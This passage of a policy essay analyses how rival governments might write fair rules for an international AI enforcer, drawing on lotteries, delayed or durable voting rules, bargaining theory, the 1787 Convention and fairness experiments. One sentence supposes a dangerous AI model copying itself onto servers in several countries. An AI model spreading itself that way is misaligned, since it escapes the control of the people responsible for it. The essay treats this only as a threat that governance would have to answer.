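Vermeule identifies two drawbacks of veil rules, one of which is lost information. Regulators who understand an industry have often worked in it and still have friends there, while outsiders are more impartial but know less. This would be a serious problem for an AI enforcer, because many of the people who can judge whether a training run is dangerous have worked for the labs that conduct such runs. If only 20 people in the world understood a new technique and 15 of them had ties to the lab under inspection, a rule excluding anyone with such ties would leave five people in the draw. The enforcer could let the other 15 give evidence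 to the panel without voting.

Lotteries can also reduce the supply of expertise, since people have less reason to spend years preparing for a job they can get only by luck. The enforcer could avoid much of this loss by training and paying a permanent staff and drawing lots only to assign them to cases.

The other drawback is that uncertainty makes officials less energetic. If self-interest is the main motive for action, as the framers of the US Constitution believed, an official who cannot tell whether she will benefit from a decision has less reason to make one. Vermeule uses this to explain why the Constitution imposes several veil rules on Congress and hardly any on the president. The framers feared that Congress would do too much, and they wanted a vigorous executive.

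An enforcer has work of both kinds. Its rule-makers should probably be slow to act, since its mandate is meant to stay narrow. But if a dangerous model were copying itself onto servers in several countries, the enforcer might have only hours to respond, and it could not wait for a draw or rely on a commander with no stake in the result. It could draw an emergency team by lot each week and keep it on duty, but anyone who wanted to bribe or threaten the team would have a few days to do it.

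The founders could still rely partly on self-interest to motivate inspections. Rivals have strong reasons to watch each other, so the charter could let any founder demand an inspection of another's site, with inspectors chosen by lottery.

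## Whether longer time horizons or a delayed start would help

Founders can use a lottery to decide who will run an inspectorate, but they will still know whom a voting formula favours. Any uncertainty about a rule of that kind has to come from making it last longer or start later. Brennan and Buchanan expected founders to be impartial about rules that bind for decades, because nobody can see that far ahead. Vermeule agrees that distant interests are hard to predict, but he doubts that founders will give them much weight. Founders can predict the next few years fairly well and care about those years most, and they may expect somebody to bend the rule before it can hurt them.

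### How long a rule has to last

Suppose a draft charter gives extra votes to whichever of two founders has more computing power. The rule doesn't name either founder, but both know who is ahead today. Each year the rule is worth 12 units to the founder that is ahead and 2 to the other, while equal votes would be worth 8 to each. Today's leader is certain to stay ahead for five years. After that, it has a 50% chance of being ahead.

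For the first five years, the biased rule gives the leader 4 units a year more than equal votes would, a total gain of 20. From the sixth year, it gives the leader only 7 units a year on average, 1 less than equal votes would give. At that rate, the gain is gone after another 20 years. If the leader cares about every year equally, it will prefer equal votes only when the rule will last more than 25 years.

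Most governments care less about a benefit the further off it is. A discount rate measures how much less, and even a low one makes a large difference here:

| Yearly discount rate | How long the rule must last before the leader prefers equal votes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 years |
| 2% | 32 years |
| 3% | 39 years |
| 4% | 56 years |
| 5% | No length is enough |

If the leader's discount rate is above about 4.6%, the first five years matter more to it than all the later ones together, so it prefers the biased rule even if the rule is permanent. A president who faces an election in four years could easily have a higher rate. Vermeule points out that uncertainty about the distant future does not weaken this effect. It may even strengthen it, because a founder that can predict little beyond the near term has some reason to take the certain gain and ignore the rest.

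The even chance after year five matters as much as the discount rate. If the leader had a 55% chance of being ahead in later years, the rule would have to last 45 years instead of 25. At 60%, the biased rule would be worth 8 on average, the same as equal votes, and above 60% no duration would change the leader's mind. A lasting rule can make a founder impartial only if the founder thinks it may well fall behind.

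Dislike of risk strengthens the case for durable rules. Suppose the leader values each year's result on the logarithmic scale used in Forethought's model of a deal between the United States and China. It then values an even chance of 12 or 2 at about 4.9 units instead of 7. It would prefer equal votes under any rule that lasted more than about nine years, and under a permanent rule at any discount rate below about 17%. No horizon would be long enough to make it prefer equal votes if its chance of staying ahead exceeded 77%, rather than 60%. The case for durability therefore depends heavily on how much governments fear being disadvantaged by a rule, which nobody has measured.

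Some evidence from the American Constitutional Convention mostly favours the sceptics. Vermeule concludes that Mason's and Morris's appeals to the distant future did little to stop delegates from pursuing the short-term interests of their states. He also cites a 1988 study by Robert McGuire, who found that votes at the Convention correlated with the economic interests of the delegates' constituents and, less strongly, with the delegates' own.

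### Rules that later readers can undo

A rule may not last as long as its text does. In *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, the US Supreme Court wrote that its reasoning was "limited to the present circumstances". A ruling that governs no later case can't be used against the people who made it. An enforcer's judges could likewise exempt one lab's training run on the ground that its design was unusual, and then refuse to treat the decision as a precedent.

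Even when a precedent is supposed to bind, the people who set it may doubt that it will. The legal scholar Neal Katyal argued that Republicans who impeached a Democratic president in 1998 had reason to interpret the Constitution moderately, since Democrats might one day use the same interpretation against a Republican. Vermeule replies that the Republicans could expect the Democrats to explain the precedent away, which would have made Republican restraint "unilateral disarmament".

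Founders who think this way will treat a doubtful rule much as they treat a distant one. Suppose the leader in the example discounts the future at only 2% a year, but sees a 3% chance each year that somebody will overturn the charter or reinterpret it until it has no effect. Together these come to roughly 5%, which is past the limit, so the leader again wants the biased rule. A charter that is hard to reinterpret therefore improves the founders' motives while they are still drafting it. But Vermeule notes that later officials know more about how old decisions have turned out, which is a good reason to let them revise those decisions. That reason will be strong for AI.

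### Starting the rule later

The problem comes from the years that the founders can foresee, so they could start the voting rule after those years. If both founders agree that whichever rule they choose will start in the sixth year, today's leader compares 7 with 8 in every year that the rule covers. The leader then prefers equal votes, however long the rule lasts and however steeply the leader discounts the future.

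The delay has to cover the whole predictable period. If the rule started after two years, the leader would still expect three good years under it, and would want the biased rule unless it expected the rule to run for more than 15 years. Delay also does not remove the 60% limit. A founder that expects to be ahead long after the start date will choose as if there were no delay.

Vermeule finds this device in the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. A legislator who expects to lose her seat would be especially keen on an immediate raise, but she is especially unlikely to vote for a delayed one, because the money might go to the rival who beats her.

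But a legislator with a 95% chance of re-election can still expect to collect nearly all of the raise. The United States and China are in something like her position, since both will almost certainly still be powerful in five years and each can make a fair guess about which will have more computing power. A smaller country that hopes to become a leading chipmaker is much less sure where it will stand.

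Delay can also make side deals harder. The Emoluments Clause of the US Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a federal office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, until the term they were serving has ended. As Vermeule explains, a president who wants a legislator's vote can still promise her the job later, but she has less reason to believe him. By then she may have lost her seat, he may have left office, and a new Senate may refuse to confirm her. In the same way, a founder that traded its vote for control of an enforcer's office five years later would run a considerable risk of never getting it.

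A delay creates uncertainty only if it begins when somebody makes the decision. A fixed date just postpones the decision. The original Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Congress passed a ban in 1807, when, as Vermeule observes, nobody was uncertain about who would gain or lose. Similarly, if a charter said that the enforcer could set no limits before 2036, its members would write those limits in 2035 with the latest benchmark scores in front of them. Making each change in voting rules take effect five years after the vote would mean that they were always choosing for a future they could see less clearly.

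Some American legal scholars would use much longer delays. According to Election Law Blog, Akhil Amar ended *America's Unwritten Constitution* (2012) by suggesting a long delay before constitutional reforms take effect, so that the people who adopt them are less able to favour their own descendants. Edward Foley has developed the idea into a plan for a "Posterity College". Each state would send as many members as it has in the Electoral College, two former presidents from different parties would preside, and any reforms would take effect only long after the body proposed them.

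As a model for an enforcer, Foley's plan creates less uncertainty than it seems to. An American reformer may have no idea which party her great-grandchildren will support, but a delegate from Wyoming knows that her state will probably still be small. Foley also has to decide how many members each state sends, and he uses an existing formula whose winners and losers everyone knows. The founders of an enforcer have no such formula, so they would have to bargain over seats before the delay could help.

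The founders would also have to agree to the delay. Congress accepts a wait before its pay rises take effect because the Constitution already requires it, but the founders of a new authority would be under no such constraint. A leader that could get the biased rule at once would gain nothing by waiting. It might accept a delay if it couldn't get that rule and was doing well without any enforcer. If the unregulated race were worth 10 units a year to the leader for the next five years, for example, it would rather have equal votes later than now, and the follower could offer the delay as a concession.

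### What waiting costs when the danger is near

Vermeule thinks that a ten-year delay on all legislation would create a powerful veil but might be disastrous, because the country would always live under laws that ill-informed legislators had passed a decade earlier. He quotes Elster's judgement that delaying a constitution is "utopian and probably undesirable". People usually write constitutions in a crisis, when they need them quickly.

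The same is likely to be true of a world enforcer. Governments will probably create one only if they are frightened, and they will then want it to start work soon. Delaying the start to get a fairer voting rule could also carry a high risk. Suppose there is a 2% risk of an AI catastrophe in every year that nobody enforces limits, and that an enforcer would remove this risk. A five-year delay would then expose the world to a nearly 10% risk of catastrophe, or about 23% if the annual risk were 5%.

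The founders could largely avoid this problem by delaying only the provisions on which their interests clash. Reporting, monitoring and inspection, where their interests are closest, could start at once. The rules for amending the charter, appointing the director and weighting votes could start later. Technical limits are poorly suited to delay in any case, because they go out of date quickly.

Somebody still has to make decisions before the permanent rules take effect, and the founders know who would benefit from each way of making them. They might agree to act only by consensus in that period, which protects everyone but could leave the enforcer unable to stop a founder that broke the rules. A party that did well under the temporary arrangement would also have years to campaign against the permanent one. The charter would therefore have to make a rule as hard to repeal before its start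 date as after it.

### Why longer rules can mean harder bargaining

So far, making a rule last longer has made it fairer or made no difference, but it can also make the founders less willing to agree. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) modeled two states that first have to choose between two deals and then have to keep the one they chose. Earlier theorists had tended to treat these two problems as alternatives. Either deal is better for both states than none, but each state prefers a different one, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

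Political scientists call the weight that states give to later payoffs the "shadow of the future." Many had argued that a long shadow helps cooperation, because a state that values later benefits has more to lose by cheating today. Fearon accepts this, but shows that a long shadow also makes it more tempting to hold out for a better deal. To a state that cares about many future years, the better deal is worth more and a year without any deal seems a smaller sacrifice.

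In his numerical example, a state gets 1 unit a year from the deal it prefers and nothing from the other, and it loses 5 a year while there is no deal. If both states discount the future at 10% a year, they have a 63% chance of settling within a year, even in the slowest pattern of bargaining the model allows. By the same formula, their average wait is one year. At a discount rate of 2%, the average wait rises to five years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to 18%. Patience makes both states hold out longer here, whereas it made the leader in the voting example choose fairly.

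Fearon also finds that states settle sooner, on average, when the deal will be useful for only a short time. Central banks trying to steady a currency this month gain little from months of haggling, but governments drawing a permanent border may haggle for generations. Russia and Japan, for example, have never settled who owns the southern Kuril Islands.

Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for decades, so the older theory predicted that they would find a way to limit their weapons, but they raced instead. In a June 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not "cheaply" give up. An American official today could say much the same about chips.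 Poor monitoring also held back agreement in the 1950s, though Fearon thinks the dispute over terms was the bigger obstacle.

Friendly governments bargain just as stubbornly over trade. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to sign a deal ran out. Over the next decades, negotiators learned that such deadlines could be extended. The Uruguay Round stalled over farm subsidies and ran past one American deadline after another. Fearon argues that governments bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them. A world enforcer would bind them far more tightly than any trade agreement.

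His result depends on there being only two possible deals. The usual models predict that the states would agree at once if they could divide the benefits in any proportion and knew each other's costs. When they don't know each other's costs, some models predict long delays and others don't. Voting weights are easy to adjust by small amounts, so the founders might settle them fairly quickly. A long standoff is more likely over command of the enforcer's forces, because there are only a few ways to arrange it.

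Lobbyists, too, will pay more for something that lasts. *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains* (Boudreaux and Pritchard, 1994) describes William Landes and Richard Posner's 1975 theory that independent courts make legislators' deals with interest groups more valuable by making them more durable. If an exemption from a limit on AI is worth $1 billion a year to a lab that discounts at 5%, two years of it are worth just under $2 billion today, and fifty years are worth about $18 billion. The lab would therefore spend far more to get a fifty-year exemption than a two-year one.

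Boudreaux and Pritchard call the theory "seriously deficient", objecting among other things that it ignores how hard it would be for legislators, and for judges, to act together to create and keep independent courts. This is a good reason to doubt that interest groups cause judicial independence, but it doesn't make a durable privilege any less valuable to the group that holds it.

Brennan and Buchanan could accept all of this, because their founders are less able than Fearon's states to foresee which rules will favour them. Each of Fearon's states prefers the same deal for ever, so the longer the deal will last, the more the state gains by holding out for it. In the earlier example, the founders choose between extra votes for the founder that is ahead and extra votes for the one that is behind. Today's leader gains 10 units a year from the first rule for five years, and on average nothing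 after that, so its total gain is 50 whether the charter lasts ten years or a hundred. If the leader were certain to stay ahead, it would gain 1,000 from a hundred-year charter. A long charter is therefore dangerous mainly when the founders can predict their positions.

### Charters that expire

If permanent terms are too hard to settle, the founders could write temporary ones. Forethought recommends this for an international project to build AGI, in case the project turns into a world government. The members would govern it for a fixed number of years and bind themselves in advance to renegotiate, as the members of Intelsat did. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very difficult, and that people will do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. Its paper on early agreements also lists an expiry date as one way to make a deal between great powers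 more modest.

However, an expiry date removes much of the pressure towards fairness. Under a ten-year charter, the leader in the example would get 95 units from the biased rule and 80 from equal votes, so it has no reason to choose equal votes unless the others refuse to sign. The founders may agree faster on a short charter, as Fearon's model predicts, but its terms will reflect who is strong today. They could combine the two devices by agreeing now on a temporary charter for the first five years and a voting rule for the ten years after that.

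Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and it came into force in 1961. It has no end date, but after 30 years any voting member could call a conference to review how it was working. None did when that became possible in 1991, and the members added a ban on mining that year. A right of review can evidently reassure countries that are nervous about a permanent commitment without causing the agreement to collapse, at least where no country has much to gain from reopening it.

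Every renewal date creates a danger that countries will rush to strengthen their positions beforehand, and another part of the treaty deals with this. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and a country might have hurried to build more bases there before 1991. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels the claims, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, so building more bases would not have gained a country more land.

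The founders of an enforcer would need something similar, because a race before the renewal date could be very expensive. In Tullock's standard model of such contests, two equal rivals compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. Each ends up spending a quarter of the prize's value. Suppose that whoever is ahead at renewal gets 12 units a year for the next ten years and the other gets 2. The prize is the difference over the ten years, 100 units, so each spends 25. With even chances, each can expect 70 units minus the 25 it spends, or 45, compared with 80 under equal votes. The money would go into larger data centres and more capable models, which is the race the enforcer was supposed to prevent.

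A charter could grant no extra votes in the second term for computing power built during the first. That would remove one motive for racing, but not the most important one, which is bargaining power at the renewal conference. A country with far better AI than its rivals could threaten to leave, whatever the charter's rules.

Forethought suggests that rival powers might instead roughly maintain their initial balance as they grow, with each retaliating if the other grew too fast. This works only if they can observe each other's resources, if no single violation could be decisive, and if both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed a similar logic by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and neither could gain much by breaking the agreement. AI progress could be harder to observe than missile sites, which are visible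 from space, because a lab could make a large advance in software without building anything.

### Whether AI shortens the predictable period or makes positions permanent

AI could make durable rules work much better than they did in 1787, if it makes the near future harder to predict. In the voting example, everything depends on how many years of being ahead the leader can count on:

| Years the leader is sure to stay ahead | How long the rule must last, with no discounting | Highest discount rate at which a permanent rule works |
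|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 25% |
| 2 | 10 years | 11.8% |
| 5 | 25 years | 4.6% |
| 10 | 50 years | 2.3% |

The leading labs probably belong in the top row, since they often overtake one another. A leading lab would have to be very impatient to want a lasting rule that favours whoever leads. Countries change places much more slowly, so they belong lower down.

But AI could also end the uncertainty permanently. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, its position in year fifty would be as predictable as its position next year. The possibility alone is enough to change how the leading country behaves beforehand. Suppose it thinks its lead might become permanent, and that otherwise it will have even odds of being ahead after year five. If it puts the chance of a permanent lead above one in five, its overall chance of being ahead after year five is above 60%, and no horizon will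 make it prefer equal votes.

The prospect of a permanent lead is a much stronger argument for fair rules when either side might gain it. If each side is equally likely to gain the lead, each is also equally likely to hold it in later years. Permanence also makes the worst outcome worse, because the loser cannot expect to recover, and a cautious founder would be very keen to avoid that. So whether the founders can tell who will lead matters more than whether AI will make the lead permanent. On present evidence, they have a reasonably good idea, since the United States is ahead. On balance, this argues against relying on durability alone to make the rules between the two largest powers fair.

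Better evidence could come from watching how the gap between American and Chinese labs changes as AI does more AI research. If American labs pull steadily further ahead by using their best models to build the next ones, early positions will probably last. If Chinese labs keep closing the gap by copying or by finding cheaper methods, those positions could still change. Analysts would have to measure the gap in capabilities as well as in months, because if progress became ten times faster, a steady seven-month lead would contain as much progress as nearly six years do now.

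The founders could also test how far ahead anyone can predict who will lead. Forecasters with no stake in the result could predict which countries and labs will lead in two, five and ten years, and the founders could check how accurate similar past forecasts were. If forecasts became little better than guesses after a certain number of years, that would be a sensible delay before a voting rule took effect. However, past accuracy might be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion, and the leader would want to see the forecasts before agreeing to be bound by them.

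## Whether people who are uncertain of their position choose fairer rules

Lotteries, long-lasting rules and delayed start dates all rest on the assumption that people who can't tell who will gain from a rule will choose a fair one. Experimenters can test this by telling some people their position and hiding it from others. Constitutional conventions and treaty talks are harder to study because nobody can rerun them with better or worse informed delegates, but their participants resemble the founders of an enforcer much more than experimental subjects do.

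### Five experiments with an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online experiments with 2,508 people in Britain. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, with a bonus for every tree. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some fields had far more trees than others. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow. It could either help the people with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the people with the richest fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs before they chose, and the rest found out afterwards.

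In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off:

| Study | People recruited | What was distinctive | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Same task, larger sample | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
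| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | Charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect | |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing that principle were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. For example, if 40% of informed participants chose it, about 63% of uncertain participants would. The first study's much larger figure comes from a small sample, so the two big studies are a better guide.

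Participants' reasons matter too, because Buchanan and Tullock's founders are selfish and accept fair rules only to protect themselves. Weidinger and colleagues asked people to explain their choices. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil by one statistical measure, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% for whether people were liberal or conservative. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and somebody who has just decided to help the worst-off is likely to call the decision fair. The gap between fairness and caution is therefore probably smaller than measured.

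Self-protection seems to play some part. In the fourth study, participants had no one else to treat fairly, yet the veil still made them more likely to help the worst-off position. An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, found that people behind a veil gave the worst-off more priority when their choice also affected others than when it affected only themselves. A government that cared nothing for other countries might therefore still choose cautiously behind a veil, but it would probably be less generous than these volunteers.

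Participants in the fifth study saw charts of who would get what, without any sentence about helping the disadvantaged, and the veil had no significant effect on their choices. This could be a problem for a founding conference, because government analysts will reduce every draft charter to charts of that kind. However, the sample was small, and people behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the others did.

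After the harvest, the experimenters gave everyone a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off drew a rich field, so they would have earned more under the other principle. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. People who had chosen the biggest harvest and then drew a poor field mostly switched, whether or not they had been behind the veil. The second choice was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to their first choice.

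In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said that such experiments could not replace democratic decisions. The experiments resemble diplomacy even less, because each participant decided alone and anonymously, with no one to bargain with, for a harvest bonus of at most £1.50. Neither principle exempted anybody, so the studies could not show whether a veil stops people from writing privileges for themselves into the rules. Because a random draw assigned the fields, the results support lotteries more directly than they support long-lasting rules. Nobody in the experiments was, like the United States, likely but not certain to have the best position.

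### Groups that had to agree, and people who chose voting rules

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's older experiment comes closer to a founding because it required each of 34 groups of five university students to agree on a principle for distributing income. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents, describes the procedure. Each student first played four paid practice rounds alone, choosing a principle and then being randomly assigned to one of five income classes. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one principle, for higher stakes and without knowing exactly what incomes it would produce.

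According to Weidinger and colleagues' summary, Frohlich and Oppenheimer found support among students for setting a minimum income and then seeking a high average. This falls between Rawls's choice and Harsanyi's. An enforcer's charter could similarly guarantee every country some access to civilian AI and choose the remaining rules for how well they prevent accidents. But the students began as equals, and none could have done better than the others by refusing to agree. The United States probably could.

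Another laboratory experiment dealt with voting weights, which the founders of an enforcer would have to settle. Participants chose a voting system for a committee whose members each represented a group of a different size. A member's number of votes can be a poor measure of its power. Suppose three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. They could join a coalition in six orders, and in each order one member brings the total to at least 51. The largest member does so in four of the orders and the others in one each, so the member with 49 votes is no more powerful than the member with one. Economists call the share of orders in which a member does this its Shapley-Shubik power.

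Participants who did not know which group they represented preferred systems that made this power proportional to each group's size, while those who knew preferred systems that favoured their own group. Forethought's Intelsat plan gives the United States 52% of the votes, which by the same measure is all of the power over any decision that needs a simple majority. A delegate who did not know which country she represented would be unlikely to accept that.

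Impartial people can still choose poor rules. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues had people choose how many votes a policy should need to pass. Participants knew the range of possible gains and losses but not their own. In a hypothetical ten-member council where each supporter of a policy gains 1 unit and each opponent loses 3, the policy does more good than harm only if at least eight members gain, so the best rule requires eight votes. If supporters gain 3 and opponents lose 1, three votes are enough.

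Participants adjusted the required majority in the right direction, but not far enough, because they kept being drawn to simple majority rule. On average, their choices would have captured only 63% of the available gains. Founders of an enforcer could make the same mistake in good faith. If they let a bare majority order a country to close its data centres, they could greatly harm a minority that none of them expected to belong to.

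### What delegates did in 1787 and after

The American Constitutional Convention is less encouraging. Robert McGuire found that votes there followed the economic interests of delegates' constituents more closely than the delegates' own. Mason and Morris had appealed to the delegates' concern for their own descendants, but constituents could press a delegate to serve his state's interests instead. Someone negotiating the rules for an AI enforcer will also answer to a government whose interests change much more slowly than her own.

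A correlation between interests and votes can still be interpreted in several ways. A delegate from a trading port may have sincerely believed that free trade was good for everybody. Delegates with opposing interests may also have blocked one another and produced a fairly even-handed text. The Convention recorded its votes by state, so historians have to use notes and speeches to reconstruct how individual delegates voted.

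Historians could use the same votes to test a more specific prediction of Buchanan and Tullock's theory. If uncertainty makes people impartial, delegates' interests should predict their votes on taxes and trade, where they could easily see who would gain, much better than their votes on the design of the courts, where they could not. If interests predicted both equally well, that would be evidence against the theory.

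Some political scientists have coded 16 constitutions for the power that each gives some people over others, and tried to infer from the pattern how uncertain the drafters were. This lets researchers compare countries whose drafters left few records. But a constitution used to infer its drafters' uncertainty cannot also be evidence that uncertainty produced its rules. A convincing test needs a separate measure of what the drafters expected, such as opinion polls, private letters or forecasts of the next election.

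It would also have to separate different kinds of uncertainty. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1789 that the American Constitution seemed likely to last, but that nothing was certain except death and taxes. Doubt about whether rules will last makes drafters plan less far ahead, but it doesn't make them impartial.

Canada's history shows that a requirement for unanimity can be abandoned. In 1971 Canadian leaders dropped a package of constitutional changes because one provincial premier rejected it, and convention required every province to agree. Ten years later they adopted a different agreement with the support of nine of the ten provinces. Buchanan and Tullock relied on each party's power to refuse, but when the other parties know who is refusing, they may decide they don't need that party's consent. The founders of an enforcer could proceed without a small country's consent, but they could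 hardly proceed without China's.

### Negotiators who do not know who will gain

The closest evidence about states comes from research on international regimes, the rules and procedures governments use to manage shared problems such as pollution or fishing. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young proposed a model he called institutional bargaining. He is not the Young who doubted that a generality clause would work.

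Most theories of bargaining assume that each side knows its options and what they are worth. According to Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, Young thought that real negotiators seldom know this, and that their ignorance helps them. For example, two countries might share a migrating fish stock. If both know that the fish will spend the next decade in one country's waters, they will haggle over compensation. If neither can predict where the fish will go, both have reason to support a rule that protects the stock everywhere. Young called the first kind of negotiation distributive bargaining, because the parties divide a benefit whose size they already know, and the second integrative bargaining, because they look for ways to increase the total benefit.

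In 1989, Young borrowed the veil of uncertainty from Brennan and Buchanan to explain why the terms of an international regime might be acceptable to everyone. Regimes are hard to change, and usually every state has to consent, so each wants terms it could accept if its circumstances changed. Young (1980), in *International Regimes*, wrote that actors will "virtually never" operate behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. The two views are compatible, and *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes Rawls's veil from the veil of uncertainty.

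Young's model predicts that states will reach agreement only if a veil of uncertainty exists and all the participants regard at least one option as equitable. Young also expected sudden crises to help. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985, for example, helped by drawing attention back to a common danger. A serious AI accident might help in the same way, but only if it did not reveal which country was far ahead.

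Young and Gail Osherenko tested these and other hypotheses in six case studies of environmental and resource issues in the Arctic. They found evidence against only two of the hypotheses, each in a single case. But Young was testing his own model, and five of the six cases ended in an agreement. To show that a veil helps negotiators succeed, researchers also need to know how often negotiators fail behind one. Hasenclever and colleagues make this criticism of research on regimes generally, and Young and Osherenko described their project as a beginning.

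In *The Study of International Regimes*, Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) found little support for the theory that regimes depend on a dominant state, which counts against the crudest account of bargaining from strength. But they left room for the sceptics. They thought that power still mattered, and that some regimes looked more like deals between states that knew quite well what each option was worth.

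They also describe how the First World War interrupted talks on a regime for Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago. The regime that governments created in 1920 was radically different from the proposals of 1914. Forethought sees a similar danger in delaying a deal over AI.

### When uncertainty makes agreement harder

Uncertainty about the problem can discourage states from acting. *International Institutions in an Uncertain Environment* (Dietz, 2015) compares two successful efforts to create environmental regimes, on the ozone layer and on long-lasting chemical pollutants, with two failures, on forests and on Arctic haze (polluted air over the far north). Dietz found that states tolerated scientific uncertainty better when it affected only the benefits of acting and the costs looked low.

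An enforcer would require the United States to give up part of its valuable lead in AI for an uncertain benefit. American officials can see what they would lose, but nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. Countries that are behind have less to give up. Dietz's finding therefore suggests that uncertainty about the danger would make the United States, whose agreement matters most, reluctant to accept an enforcer.

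*Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* (2002) argues that early uncertainty makes disputes over shares worse. In the 1970s, coastal states gained control of the waters up to 200 miles from their shores and had to decide who could fish there. The article examines Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada, and attributes much of the poor management that followed to these disputes.

It also links uncertainty to vague rights. A boat owner who cannot tell what a precise quota will cost her may prefer to leave it loosely defined. Norwegian managers, for example, gave some vessels a maximum quota but guaranteed only part of it, and left the boats to compete for the rest. Founders of an enforcer might likewise ban "unsafe" training runs because none of them could predict whose runs a precise definition would cover, and leave later officials to argue over what the word means. Young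 and Osherenko similarly thought that a simple formula could help negotiators agree but might leave much to settle afterwards.

The fishing disputes took place in countries that were already politically divided, and the article acknowledges that uncertainty might work differently when people are writing a true constitution. A founding conference for an enforcer would resemble both situations, because it would be writing new rules but its main members have been rivals for decades.

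The subject of a negotiation also matters. German researchers distinguished between goods that a country values for themselves, such as butter, and goods that it values by comparison with what its rivals have, such as guns. They expected states to cooperate more readily over the first kind, and Hasenclever and colleagues report that data on East-West conflicts during the Cold War supported this. Clean air is mostly the first kind of good and military AI is closer to the second, so the Arctic cases probably make agreement on an enforcer look easier than it would be.

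### Why the three kinds of evidence do not settle the matter

People who know their position tend to favour rules that benefit it, both in the experiment on voting weights and at the Convention of 1787, though self-interest does not explain everything in either setting. Uncertainty made people more generous in most of the experiments but made Scandinavian and Canadian fishing disputes worse.

Part of the explanation may be that these people were uncertain about different things. Weidinger's participants did not know which field they would get, but they knew how each principle would affect every field. A fishing company knows whether it owns large trawlers or small boats, but may have little idea what a permanent quota will be worth. It still knows its own interest well enough to fight for it, and uncertainty about the quota's value gives it a reason to hold out or keep the terms vague. American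 negotiators would be more like the fishing company, because they know that their country leads in AI but not how much an enforcer's powers will matter in twenty years.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Experimenters recorded which rule people preferred, McGuire examined how delegates voted, and Young mainly asked whether states agreed at all. Two equally uncertain great powers might quickly agree on a charter that exempted them both. That would be a success in Young's model, although everyone else would have reason to call it unfair.

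None of this research covers sovereign states creating a body that could overpower them. In the laboratory, the experimenter enforces the rules, and no participant can seize control. Environmental regimes rarely have any force of their own, so a state that regrets joining can ignore the rules or leave. The Convention of 1787 is the closest case, because it created a government with an army and the power to tax. But on the day Mason spoke about the delegates' descendants, the delegates put off a proposal to let the union use force against a state that failed in its duties, which is a question the founders of an AI enforcer would have to decide.

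A lab participant who chooses a bad rule loses a small bonus, and a government that dislikes a pollution treaty can stop complying. But a government that helps create an enforcer stronger than itself may never be able to correct a mistake. That could make it more cautious, as Brennan and Buchanan expected, or make it insist on a veto, as the great powers did when they designed the UN.

### An experiment that would tell more

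Experimenters could test which reaction is stronger by having groups of three write a charter for an enforcer. Two members would be rivals for the lead, and the third would have no chance of winning it. Each would earn a different income if the talks failed, so the strongest would have less to lose by walking away. They could negotiate freely and include exemptions, vetoes and unequal votes, but all three would have to agree to the charter. A random draw would then decide which rival took the lead.

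The experimenters would set the favourite's chance of winning the draw at 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. In half the groups, the enforcer could only impose small fines. In the other half, whoever controlled it could take most of the others' earnings for the rest of the game. People who did not know the odds would count the privileges in the finished charters, and the experimenters would record how often each kind of group failed to agree.

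Suppose 60% of the charters contained an exemption when the leader was certain, and 40% did at even odds. The experimenters would need about 97 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Eight conditions would require 776 groups of three, or 2,328 people, slightly fewer than Weidinger and colleagues recruited. The negotiations would take longer than an 11-minute online task, so the experiment would cost much more, but still far less than a single round of treaty talks.

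The results at 75% and 90% would be the most useful, since those odds are a reasonable guess at the American chance of winning an all-out race. If charters at 75% were nearly as fair as those at 50%, the two countries might already be uncertain enough to write fair rules. If they looked like the charters that groups wrote when the leader was certain, uncertainty about who will win the race would do little to make the countries' rules fairer. How the charters treated the third member would show whether two uncertain rivals protect anyone besides each other.

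Students playing for money would still be a poor substitute for governments. The experimenters could repeat a few conditions with serving diplomats and defence officials, who would negotiate on behalf of real countries using current estimates of those countries' strength. Too few officials would take part for precise statistics, but if they demanded vetoes that students at the same odds gave up, the student results would be too optimistic.

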